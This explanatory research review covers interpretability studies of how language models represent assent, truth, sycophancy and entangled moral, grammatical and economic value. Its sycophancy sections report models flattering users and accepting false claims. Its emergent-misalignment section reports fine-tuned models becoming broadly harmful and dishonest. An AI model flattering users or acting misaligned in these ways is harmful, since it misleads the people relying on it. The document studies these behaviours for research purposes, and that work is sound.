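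Reversed questions can separate value from the answer word, but not value from truth. Separating those two requires statements whose tone and truth conflict, such as "The Black Death killed millions of people" and "Nobody died of the Black Death". The first statement should be higher than the second on an axis of assent and lower on an axis of valence. The letter-order statements won't work for this test because they have no emotional content.

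### Truth and the model's own answer

Lu and colleagues used the letter-order task to check whether positions along the axis follow the truth or the model's own answer. They measured each match by its AUC.

| Model | Accuracy of answers | AUC for the model's answer | AUC for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 69% | 0.999 | 0.719 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 0.969 | 0.748 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51% | 1.000 | 0.706 |
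| Qwen2.5-14B | 92% | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% | 0.938 | 0.999 |

In the three smaller models, the axis follows the model's answer much more closely than the truth, so "assent" is a better name for it than "truth". The 14-billion-parameter model is nearly always right, which makes it hard to tell whether the axis follows its answers or the truth. In the largest model, however, the axis separated true from false statements almost perfectly, even though the model answered 22% of the questions incorrectly. If the axis represented only whether the model was about to answer "right" or "wrong", it should have matched the answers at least as well as it matched the truth.

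Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, offer a more general reason to expect directions to follow a model's own answers. They trained two sets of probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers in four base models. The first set learned only from pairs in which the model gave the correct answer the higher probability, and the second only from pairs in which it gave the incorrect answer the higher probability. They tested both sets on the same new questions, against a baseline that picks the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. Although both sets had learned from accurate labels, the first beat the baseline and the second fell below it in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

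Yu and colleagues also trained probes on pairs of incorrect answers, labelled only by which answer the model preferred. In Qwen2.5-7B, these probes still chose the correct answer to 78% of a set of school science questions, compared with 50% for the baseline. A probe can therefore appear to detect truth even if it was never trained on a correct answer.

Steering gave a similar result. A vector built to favour correct answers raised the probability of the incorrect answer more whenever that answer was already the more probable one. These experiments concern how probable an answer is, so they don't test whether "yes" has its own direction. But they fit the results from the smaller models, where a claim's position on the axis seems to depend on what the model is likely to output.

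### Truth and negation

Research on truth directions has dealt with a version of the affirmative-answer problem. Probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained this with two directions. A general truth direction works for both kinds of statement, while a polarity direction works for affirmative statements but reverses true and false for negated ones.

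*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes how to separate them with four versions of each fact. For example, "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is in Australia" is false, while "Paris is not in Australia" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false. Let $t_A$ be the mean activation for true affirmative statements minus that for false ones, and let $t_N$ be the same difference for negated statements. The general and polarity directions are then

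$$t_G = \frac{t_A + t_N}{2}, \qquad t_P = \frac{t_A - t_N}{2}$$

The polarity direction gives high scores to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and low scores to the same two statements with Australia in place of France. In effect, it measures whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not".

If we take $t_A$ as a probe and test it on negated statements, its success depends on

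$$t_A \cdot t_N = (t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

When the general direction is larger, true negated statements score above false ones. When the polarity direction is larger, the order reverses.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found this reversal in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, where they trained probes on affirmative statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, the probes got nearly every negated statement backwards. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues therefore think the two-dimensional pattern is a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed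 property of truth.

Negation also causes fewer problems in more capable models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested probes trained on affirmative statements about six topics. On negated statements, the probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B but did better than chance on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, better than chance is a weak standard, and testing only one layer per model could have understated some results.

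Lu and colleagues used only affirmative letter-order statements. Their main model's axis comes from layer 28 of 48. If Qwen resembles Llama, the general direction would probably be the stronger one by that depth. Adding negated statements, such as "'b' does not come before 'a'", would test this.

Asking for a verdict also changes the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the probes from the two conditions were almost perpendicular. The valence–assent axis may therefore be specific to judging rather than shared by everything a model represents as true. Lu and colleagues similarly predict that the axis has little influence on questions that don't ask for a judgement, such as "3 + 8 = ?".

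By contrast, prompts that asked for a verdict in different ways produced closely aligned probes. One of these prompts asked whether the model was able to evaluate the statement. The literal answer is "yes" whether the statement is true or false, so the shared direction may represent more than whether the model is about to answer "yes". But the model could have treated the prompt as an ordinary question about truth.

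Researchers can balance the answer words in advance. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, made two versions of each statement, one ending in "is correct" and the other in "is incorrect", and took the activations at the final word. In one of their methods, the true group contained true statements called correct and false statements called incorrect, so neither word could identify the group. Balancing the answer words removes this confound but not others, since their probes' scores still changed when an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters came first.

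### Support for a politician and the tone of a tweet

A model can distinguish different kinds of approval even if it gives its verdicts along one axis. When Burnham's prompt asked for the "sentiment" of a tweet about a politician without defining the term, the labels matched those for emotional tone much more often than those for the author's opinion. On Burnham's second set of 2,000 tweets, which people had labelled for emotional tone, asking for valence worked slightly better than asking for sentiment.

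These results are about models' answers and are compatible with a shared axis. A model could work out tone and opinion separately, then use the same direction to answer whichever question it is asked. To test this, researchers could give a model tweets that support a politician in miserable language and ask about tone and support in separate prompts. If the projection switched sides when the question changed, the axis would represent the answer rather than a fixed property of the tweet.

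### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found that agreeing with a user and praising the user have separate directions. They had users make claims such as "18 − 12 = 5" and used only questions the model could answer correctly on its own. They counted accepting a correct claim as genuine agreement and accepting an incorrect one as sycophantic agreement. For praise, they added phrases such as "You are brilliant" to the replies, varying the wording so that no single phrase would define the direction. They then computed a difference-of-means direction for each behaviour.

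In Qwen3-30B, the praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer. The two agreement directions were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a similarity of 0.99, but their similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 before partly recovering.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the model has two kinds of agreement. Suppose it has one direction for agreeing, with a signal of size $a$, and a perpendicular direction for whether the user's claim is correct, with a signal of size $c$. If all four combinations are equally common, comparing genuine agreement with everything else gives the sum of the two signals, and comparing sycophantic agreement with everything else gives their difference. The cosine between the results is

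$$\frac{a^2 - c^2}{a^2 + c^2}$$

As the cosine falls from 0.99 to 0.07, the correctness signal grows from about 7% to about 93% of the size of the agreement signal. Under these assumptions, the model keeps a single representation of agreement throughout and gradually adds one of whether the claim is true. This would still be evidence that approval and truth are not completely merged, because the model could represent its agreement with a claim separately from the claim's correctness.

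Vennemeyer and colleagues also used steering to change each behaviour separately. In Qwen3-30B, steering sycophantic agreement changed its rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the more affected of the other two behaviours changed by 1.0. Part of this selectivity comes from the design, because the model already accepted every correct claim and so genuine agreement could not increase. Praise could have increased more, but it stayed almost unchanged. The separation was less clear in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering praise changed it by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

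*Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, distinguishes praise for a person, for how they did something, and for the result. Most of the excessive praise it found was for results, so a model can exaggerate the quality of someone's work without changing its position on any claim.

People who rate chatbots make similar distinctions. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that their ratings of sycophancy fell into three parts, which were uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People saw excitement as positive, obsequiousness as negative, and uncritical agreement as neither in itself. How much a chatbot approves of what people say is therefore a poor guide to how pleasant they find the chatbot.

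## How moral content spills into other judgments of value

Even when a model keeps agreement, praise and truth partly separate, one kind of goodness can still distort its rating of another. Cho and colleagues tested this with sentences that described good or terrible deeds and were either well or badly written. In many models, immoral content lowered the ratings of a sentence's grammar and of the price of an object that happened to be nearby.

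One of the researchers, Anna Leshinskaya, had earlier tried with Chakroff to separate moral from hedonic value in GPT-3.5's embeddings (*Value as Semantic Embedding*, 2023). The first version of "Value Entanglement", a 2025 workshop paper, compared only morality and grammar, and the latest version adds economic value.

### Two sets of 68 sentences

Both sets start from the same 17 scenarios, which are seven good deeds, three neutral acts such as taking the elevator, and seven wrongs. For the grammar set, the researchers wrote four versions of each scenario with more and more errors. Two groups of native English speakers then rated the sentences from −10 to 10, one group for morality and the other for grammar. These are the average ratings for one scenario:

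| Errors | Sentence | Grammar | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult. | 8.22 | −9.57 |
| 1 | The same, but with "they was" | 0.14 | −8.89 |
| 2–3 | I abandon my children at rest stop because they being difficult. | −3.78 | −9.57 |
| 4 or more | I abandons me childrens at rests stops because they behaviors difficult many days ago. | −7.43 | −8.78 |

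The grammar ratings fall steadily while the moral ratings barely change. Across all 68 sentences, the correlation between the two is only 0.05. A few of the counted errors are not grammatical mistakes. For example, "I sell counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients" is counted as having one error, but it only changes the tense of the original, and people rated its grammar slightly higher. This has little effect on the comparison with models, which uses the human ratings rather than the error counts.

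The price set uses the same scenarios but adds an irrelevant object at four price levels. For example, the kidney donor notices the nurse's watch, which is a $25 Casio, a $450 Seiko, a $7,500 Omega or a $39,500 Patek Philippe. The correlation between price and morality is again 0.05.

Nobody collected human price ratings for these sentences, so the baseline is the retail price, which is weaker than human ratings would be. Models had to rate each sentence by the value of "the purchasable good involved in the scenario", but some sentences contain more than one such good. In one, the narrator sells counterfeit medicine next to a wall clock, and a careful person might rate the medicine instead of the clock.

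### Which models show the effect

Each model rated ten randomly chosen sentences at a time on one kind of value, over 100 rounds. Qwen2.5 7B gave the error-free sentence about the abandoned children −3.77 for grammar, almost the same score people gave the version with two or three errors. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water.

The table shows how closely models' ratings followed the property being rated and how closely they followed morality. If a model rated grammar as people do, the value in the first column would be about 0.05.

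| Model | Grammar ratings and morality | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Price ratings and morality | Price ratings and retail price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
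| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

In the main comparison of 31 models, moral content significantly affected grammar ratings in 11 models, all with open weights, and price ratings in 19. Two small closed models, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, showed the effect on price but not on grammar. The large closed models showed neither effect.

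Closed weights don't seem to protect a model, though. GPT-3.5 is closed, and its grammar ratings followed morality more closely than those of any other chat model. Parameter count was almost uncorrelated with both effects, and GPT-OSS 20B did much better than Qwen2.5 72B. Models from the same family tended to behave alike, so Cho and colleagues suspect that training methods matter more.

The significance tests treat the 68 sentences as independent, although they come from only 17 scenarios. The weakest significant correlations, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's 0.28 for price, could therefore depend on a few odd scenarios. Correlations like 0.73 and 0.89 are much harder to explain that way.

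### Definitions, examples and reasoning

Some of the confusion comes from how models interpret a short prompt. Cho and colleagues tested three changes to the prompt on the models that had shown an effect. When they added a definition of each kind of value, the effect remained significant in 6 of 11 models for grammar and 5 of 19 for price. The definition of economic value included an instruction to set aside "any moral or emotional connotations". With it, the correlation between OLMo's price and moral ratings fell from 0.89 to 0.01, so that model could evidently distinguish the two once the question was clear.

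Asking models to reason step by step before giving a rating removed the effect of moral content on grammar ratings in all 11 models and on price ratings in all but four. The problem therefore mostly affects ratings given without written reasoning. Adding a few rated examples helped much less. The effect remained in 10 of 11 models for grammar and 16 of 19 for price, and in Qwen2.5 7B the correlation between grammar and moral ratings rose from 0.48 to 0.72.

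### The same overlap in activations

The researchers also built a direction for each kind of value, using the difference of means at the last token. They built the moral direction from 48 heroic deeds and 48 terrible ones, the grammar direction from correct and incorrect sentences, and the price direction from expensive and cheap things, such as a Fabergé egg and a plastic Easter egg. The moral direction tracked human ratings of 464 other scenarios. None of the three directions tracked the size of animals, the temperature of US states or the wetness of weather.

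In Qwen2.5 7B, the grammar set's projections onto the moral and grammar directions had a correlation of up to 0.75, at layer 21. At that layer, moral content explained between 1.4 and 3 times as much of the variation along the grammar direction as grammatical errors did, depending on which of the paper's two published analyses one uses. The effect is weaker at other layers.

The results for price are stranger. In early layers, good deeds projected towards the expensive end, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.37 in three models. In middle layers the sign reversed:

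| Model | Early layers | Middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | −0.80 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.25 | −0.47 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.33 | −0.56 |

In Qwen's middle layers, sentences about good deeds therefore fall at the cheap end of this direction, yet the model gives the objects in them higher prices. Projections onto the direction can't determine the rating in any simple way.

The choice of examples may partly explain the reversal. The cheap items included a paper airplane, a rocking horse and an inflatable pool float, so the direction might also separate innocent things from grand ones. Cho and colleagues tested whether the direction reflected familiar brands. They replaced each branded item with a generic one, such as "a famous painting" for a Banksy painting, and still found positive correlations with morality, as high as 0.78 in Qwen2.5 7B. This makes brand names an unlikely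 cause, but it doesn't test whether the innocence of the cheap items is one.

Base models are poor at using rating scales, so the researchers compared them with instruction-tuned models only on activations. Both kinds had significant correlations, so pretraining alone can produce some of the overlap. In Qwen2.5 7B, tuning made no significant difference at the layers compared. In Mistral Small 24B, however, the correlations of the base and tuned models differed by 1.07 on the grammar set and 1.31 on the price set. Correlations range from −1 to 1, so a gap larger than 1 means they had opposite signs. Post-training can evidently reverse the relationship as well as strengthen or weaken it.

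Outsiders can't inspect the activations of closed models, so Cho and colleagues used embedding models from OpenAI and Google as stand-ins. In OpenAI's embeddings, projections onto a grammar direction correlated at 0.68 with human moral ratings but only 0.14 with human grammar ratings. The researchers suggest that closed chat models may have a similar overlap that later processing overrides. This is weak evidence, because an embedding model is a different system from a chat model, and a direction that barely measures grammar can't show much about how grammar and morality are related.

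### Why the distortion runs mostly one way

Bad grammar hardly affected the models' moral ratings. In every chat model tested, these ratings had a correlation of at least 0.91 with human moral ratings and less than 0.1 with human grammar ratings. Cho and colleagues aren't certain why the effect is so much stronger in one direction, but they suggest that training may emphasise morality more than the other kinds of value.

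Two overlapping directions can produce this asymmetry if one property simply varies more than the other. Suppose a sentence has a moral score $m$ and a grammar score $g$, which are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. Moral differences have size $M$ along one direction, grammatical differences have size $G$ along another, and the cosine between the directions is $c$. The projections are then

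$$\text{moral projection} = Mm + cGg, \qquad \text{grammar projection} = Gg + cMm$$

The overlap $c$ is the same in both projections. But if $M = 3$, $G = 1$ and $c = 0.3$, the grammar projection is $g + 0.9m$, which has a correlation of 0.67 with morality. The moral projection is $3m + 0.3g$, which has a correlation of only 0.10 with grammar.

The stimuli make this explanation plausible because the deeds range from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, while the grammar ranges only from correct to clumsy but mostly understandable. If size is the reason, a set with minor misdeeds and completely scrambled sentences should show a weaker asymmetry or even the opposite one. The asymmetry in activations is already incomplete, since grammatical errors had a small but significant effect on moral projections in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral Small 24B at the layers where the overlap was greatest.

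### Reversing the moral direction

To find out whether the moral direction causes the distortion, the researchers changed it while models were rating sentences. They used a version of ablation with an adjustable strength:

$$h' = h - \alpha(h \cdot u)u$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is ordinary ablation, which removes everything along $u$. With $\alpha = 2$, which they call double ablation, the projection changes sign. For example, a projection of 3 becomes 0 after ordinary ablation and −3 after double ablation. They applied it at every token, one layer at a time.

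Single ablation did not reliably make even moral ratings less accurate. Cho and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that models may store moral information redundantly. Their measure, the correlation with human ratings, may also have contributed. Suppose a model adds up a moral signal of size 3 along $u$ and another of size 4 stored elsewhere. Single ablation reduces the total from 7 to 4, which leaves all the sentences in the same order and barely changes the correlation. Double ablation reduces it to 1, which is small enough that noise can start to matter.

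Double ablation of the moral direction in Qwen2.5 7B's middle layers lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68. It also raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and retail prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, and moved its grammar ratings closer to human ones. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral Small 24B showed the same pattern. Ratings of animal size and other control properties didn't change, so the intervention was not just disrupting the models in general.

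It may seem odd that damaging one judgement improves another. Suppose a model's grammar rating is $g + bm$, where $b$ is the unwanted influence of morality. Its correlation with true grammar is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}$$

With $b = 0.6$, the correlation is 0.86, and it rises to 1 as $b$ falls to 0. Reversing the moral direction lowers $b$, which improves the ratings unless $b$ falls too far below 0. At $b = -0.6$, the correlation would be back at 0.86, and the model would rate immoral sentences as more grammatical than equally grammatical moral ones.

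The experiment is therefore good evidence that the moral direction affects the other ratings, but weaker evidence that this direction is the only source of the distortion, because double ablation could also be cancelling moral influence from elsewhere. In the abstract of the workshop version, Cho and colleagues described the conflation as "repaired" by ablation. In the latest version, they warn that suppressing morality is not an ideal solution, since it could make a model's behaviour worse in many other ways.

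### Moral content or pleasant tone

Good deeds are usually pleasant to read about and bad ones unpleasant, so the models might be responding to valence rather than morality. We can't tell which from the original sentences, because Claude Opus 4.8's ratings of their morality and valence had a correlation of 1.00 in each set.

Cho and colleagues therefore wrote two control sets with 17 morally neutral scenarios, from sinking into a hot bath to finding a dead rat behind a cupboard. They gave these the same four levels of grammatical error or price, and tested the models that had shown an effect on the moral sets. These are some of the correlations between the ratings, with valence measured on the neutral sets and morality on the original ones:

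| Model | Grammar and valence | Grammar and morality | Price and valence | Price and morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | not tested | not tested | 0.49 | 0.46 |

Across all 30 combinations of model and set, the mean correlation was 0.28 for valence and 0.48 for morality, and valence had the smaller correlation in 27 of them. For grammar, the valence correlation was smaller in all 11 models and significant only in Gemma-3 4B. Pleasant tone therefore doesn't explain most of the effect.

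The results for price are more mixed. Valence correlated significantly with price ratings in 8 of 19 models. It did better than morality in three cases, all of them price ratings. One of these was Qwen2.5 7B, the model used for most of the detailed experiments, where mentioning a hot bath raised the model's estimate of an object's price.

The neutral scenes may also understate the role of valence. An attack meant to kill as many people as possible is surely more unpleasant than a dead rat. If the neutral scenes cover a narrower range of valence, their correlations would be smaller even if models responded only to valence.

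A second pair of control sets avoids this problem by varying both properties in the same sentences. In one scenario, a market trader has a terrible morning but runs after a customer who has overpaid. In its counterpart, the trader sells out by noon and keeps the extra money. Claude Opus 4.8 gave both a valence of 5.0, but rated the first 7.0 for morality and the second 2.8. The correlation between morality and valence fell from 1.00 to 0.57 for grammar and 0.67 for price, so the new sets only partly separate morality from valence.

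Cho and colleagues report results on these sets for Qwen2.5 7B alone. The correlation between its moral and grammar ratings was 0.38, and 0.30 after they controlled for valence. For price, it was 0.45 before and 0.46 after. They conclude that the entanglement reflects moral value specifically. This is reasonable for grammar, where both tests agree. For price in this model, moral content and pleasantness each seem enough to shift the rating. The second test also uses Claude's ratings instead of human ones, and one overall valence score may not capture how a model responds to a bad morning followed by a kind act.

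Moral and grammar ratings might also be correlated because wrongdoing and bad grammar are both unusual in text. In Qwen2.5 7B, a sentence's improbability under the model had a correlation of −0.59 with its grammar rating but only −0.15 with its moral rating. After controlling for improbability, the two ratings still had a correlation of 0.49, so rarity doesn't explain the effect.

### A conjecture about emergent misalignment

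Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Cho and colleagues conjecture that it has the same cause as value entanglement. They suggest that the training "alters (or flips)" one or more entangled value axes, and that the harm spreads because different kinds of value were already close together in the model. They plan to test this. No direct test seems to have appeared since, but other studies are relevant to parts of the conjecture.

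The conjecture implies that training on one kind of badness should produce others, even when the training data has no moral content. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on unpopular aesthetic tastes made several models broadly misaligned. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that training on invalid solutions to maths problems makes a model more prone to evil responses. Goodness may spread too. In preliminary results from a course project, *some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, training on good answers about bioethics improved answers about environmental policy.

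Training on one value should also affect another more if their activation directions were already close. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, 2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured how their behaviour changed on 66 values. The similarity between two values' activation directions before training had a rank correlation of 0.45 with how much training on one affected the other. The similarity between their written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05. But these were all values that a developer might want a chatbot to have, so the study didn't compare different kinds of goodness, such as morality and grammar.

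*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for prompts. The further a prompt's activations were from those of the harmful training data, the less evil the trained model's answer was, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This was partly due to format, since putting the same content into code instead of advice reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average, which entangled values alone wouldn't explain.

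Li and colleagues also have evidence against a single axis. In one model, the misalignment directions produced by bad medical advice and by insecure code were almost perpendicular, with a mean cosine similarity of −0.04. When they ablated the insecure-code direction in the model trained on medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.48% to 15.28%. The conjecture could still hold, because it allows for more than one axis, but its proponents would then need to specify which axis each kind of training affects.

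The training also doesn't seem to reverse what a direction stands for. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) added an honesty direction from Llama-3.3-70B to a copy of the model that had become misaligned after training on risky financial advice. The copy's honesty score rose from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%, so the direction still made the model more honest. The training could have moved the model towards the dishonest end of an unchanged axis, which would count as "altering" it but not as flipping it.

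*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* offers a rival explanation. It found that models can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that misbehaving generally is a more stable and efficient solution. The two explanations may be compatible, since entangled values could be why the general solution is more efficient.

A more direct approach would be to break the links between traits in advance. A forum post, *engineering the generalisation landscape of llms*, describes a way of doing this that made models more resistant to broad misalignment, though it targeted behavioural traits rather than kinds of value. Researchers could test the conjecture by measuring how much the moral and grammar directions overlap in many models, then training each model on harmless but ungrammatical answers. If Cho and colleagues are right, moral behaviour should get worse, most of all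 in the models with the greatest overlap.

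## Whether moral judgment has machinery of its own

Moral content can shift a model's ratings of grammar and price, which would be easier to explain if the model used the same components for every kind of evaluation. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether moral judgement in people is distinct from other kinds of judgement. The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel argued that it is a domain of its own. On this view, children think hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says, but calling a teacher by first name is wrong only if the school forbids it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* calls this work enormously influential, but eight of its sections cover debates about whether the distinction exists, what it is and why it matters.

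Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, argued in 2001 that moral judgements come mostly from quick intuitions and that reasoning follows. On accounts like Haidt's, judging a theft is one use of a general capacity for evaluation. *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* (2008) compares Turiel's tradition with another general account, in which people learn norms, feel motivated to comply with them, and want to punish those who don't. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, reports that many have concluded from recent research that moral judgement is not a distinctive kind of judgement.

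Researchers can test what individual components of a language model do by copying or removing them. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) did this in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They found that moral verdicts rely mostly on the same components as other verdicts, although the models also distinguish between kinds of standard.

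### Pairs that differ in one standard

A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" is about morality, asks for a judgement of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A component that affects the answer could be responding to any of these three features. To separate them, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases in which one is better than the other by a particular standard.

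| Kind of pair | Number | Example (better / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child |
| Prudential (a person's own interests) | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| Epistemic (quality of evidence) | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic |
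| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after steady rain / severe drought |

The descriptive pairs don't involve anyone's conduct. The moral pairs and the 107 pairs about other norms are the same length and use the same sentence templates, so differences in form can't explain much. Five people rated 242 candidate pairs without knowing their categories, and 227 were kept based on those ratings. On a scale from 0 to 3, the raters gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 and the pairs about other norms 0.2.

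Every phrase was presented to each model in two main frames. Both began with two example sentences, one calling a day at the beach good and one calling a flat tyre bad. The phrase came next, followed by either "is morally" or just "is". The model's score for a phrase was the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable" and "good", minus that of 14 negative ones. Its preference within a pair was the better version's score minus the worse version's.

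### From patching to shares

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. To measure what one head contributes, Liga and colleagues used activation patching, running the model on the worse version of a pair with that head's output copied from the better version. The resulting change in the score is the head's effect, $e_h$. They repeated this for every head and converted the effects into shares:

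$$\text{share}_h = \frac{|e_h|}{\sum_{k}|e_k|}$$

Suppose a model has four heads, with effects of 0.30, 0.10, −0.05 and 0.05 on a moral pair. The absolute effects add up to 0.50, so the first head's share is 60%. On an etiquette pair, the effects are 0.12, 0.04, −0.02 and 0.02. Every effect is 2.5 times smaller, but the first head's share is still 60%. The ratio of its moral share to its etiquette share is therefore 1, which gives no evidence that it specialises in morality.

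Comparing raw effects on moral and neutral prompts alone could have misled a researcher into labelling nearly every head "moral". In an earlier set of prompts, 86–100% of the heads in each base model had a larger average effect on moral pairs than on descriptive ones. In one model, that difference almost disappeared when the comparison pairs concerned other norms and also ended in "is morally".

The researchers used this earlier set to choose the ten heads in each model whose effects were most clearly larger on moral pairs, then tested those heads on the 227 new pairs.

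### The same heads for morals and manners

The table shows the ten heads' share on moral pairs divided by their share on pairs about other norms, averaged over the 14 models. The intervals are 97.5% for the first two rows and 95% for the others.

| Frame | Ratio | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Example sentences, then "is morally" | 1.00 | 0.92–1.07 |
| Example sentences, then "is" | 0.90 | 0.84–0.96 |
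| No example sentences, "is morally" | 1.12 | 1.05–1.18 |
| No example sentences, "is socially" | 1.08 | 1.02–1.14 |

Liga and colleagues had decided in advance to treat ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 as too close to 1 to matter, and all four intervals fall inside that range. The first result is stronger than it looks because the researchers had selected these heads using moral pairs, which made a small advantage for moral pairs likely even if the heads had no special connection with morality.

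They also looked for heads with a larger moral share. With "morally" in the prompt, ten heads chosen on half of the new moral pairs had a ratio of 1.04 on the other half. Ten heads chosen on pairs about other norms had a ratio of 1.01 for their own category. Selecting heads for moral share worked no better than selecting heads to separate one kind of non-moral norm from another.

A head can have a large share without being necessary, so the researchers also replaced the ten heads' outputs with their averages over all prompts. With "morally" in the prompt, this removed a median of 23% of the preference on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms. Without that word, it removed 18% and 21%. Replacing random sets of ten heads removed about 1%. Most of the preference remained in every case, so these heads are only part of the process.

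To check that the result didn't depend on their own phrases, Liga and colleagues tested the models on 400 short scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark with acceptable acts, such as training a dog to shake hands, and unacceptable ones, such as smothering a baby. Removing the ten heads shrank the difference in score between the two groups by 37–39%, compared with 1–3% for random heads. The models could still mostly tell the groups apart. With one of the three prompts, for example, the AUC fell only from 0.90 to 0.86. The heads therefore matter for moral judgements on independently written text, but every ETHICS scenario is moral, so the test can't show whether the heads are specific to morality.

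### Luck, verdict words and choices

The ten heads' share of the effect was about a fifth larger on pairs about other norms than on descriptive pairs. The descriptive pairs were also the only ones without a person in them, so the difference might come from either the norms or the presence of a person. The researchers therefore added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to someone but nobody's conduct is judged, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads' share on these pairs was the same as on pairs about norms (a ratio of 1.00) and 1.22 times their share on pairs about things. With "morally", their share on the new pairs was about halfway between their shares on the other two kinds.

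So at least half of the apparent preference for norms is a preference for phrases about people. Even on pairs about things, the heads' share was about four times that of ten random heads. "Evaluation circuit" is a better name for them than "normative circuit", let alone "moral circuit". One weakness is that three language models, rather than the five human raters, checked the luck pairs.

Moral judgments also seem to share a direction with judgments about other norms. For each model, Liga and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction from the better and worse versions of pairs about other norms. Adding this direction to the last token's activation, three-quarters of the way through the model, raised the scores of moral, other-norm and descriptive phrases in all 14 models. The direction had a cosine similarity of 0.72–0.94 with one built from moral pairs.

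All of these tests read the verdict from words such as "good" and "wrong". A model has only one output vector for "good", whatever the word describes, so the shared machinery might partly be machinery for producing those words. To check this, the researchers showed each model both versions of a pair as options A and B and asked it to choose. Removing the ten heads still reduced the preference on moral pairs by a median of 24%, compared with 5% for random heads. But the reduction was larger than for all 20 random sets in only 6 of the 14 models, and in two models the preference grew stronger. The evidence for a shared mechanism is therefore good for verdicts given in evaluative words and much weaker for choices.

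### What the models keep apart

When prompted, the models can usually identify which standard applies. Liga and colleagues gave them five example sentences followed by "[phrase] is a matter of", then compared the probabilities of words for the five standards. In 81–92% of cases, depending on the model, the standard with the highest probability was the one human raters had chosen, compared with 20% for guessing.

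Information about the standard is present even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. A linear classifier could identify the standard in 83% of cases from the outputs of the ten evaluation heads alone. It did just as well with ten random heads, so the standard can be read from many parts of the model, including parts that treat all the standards alike.

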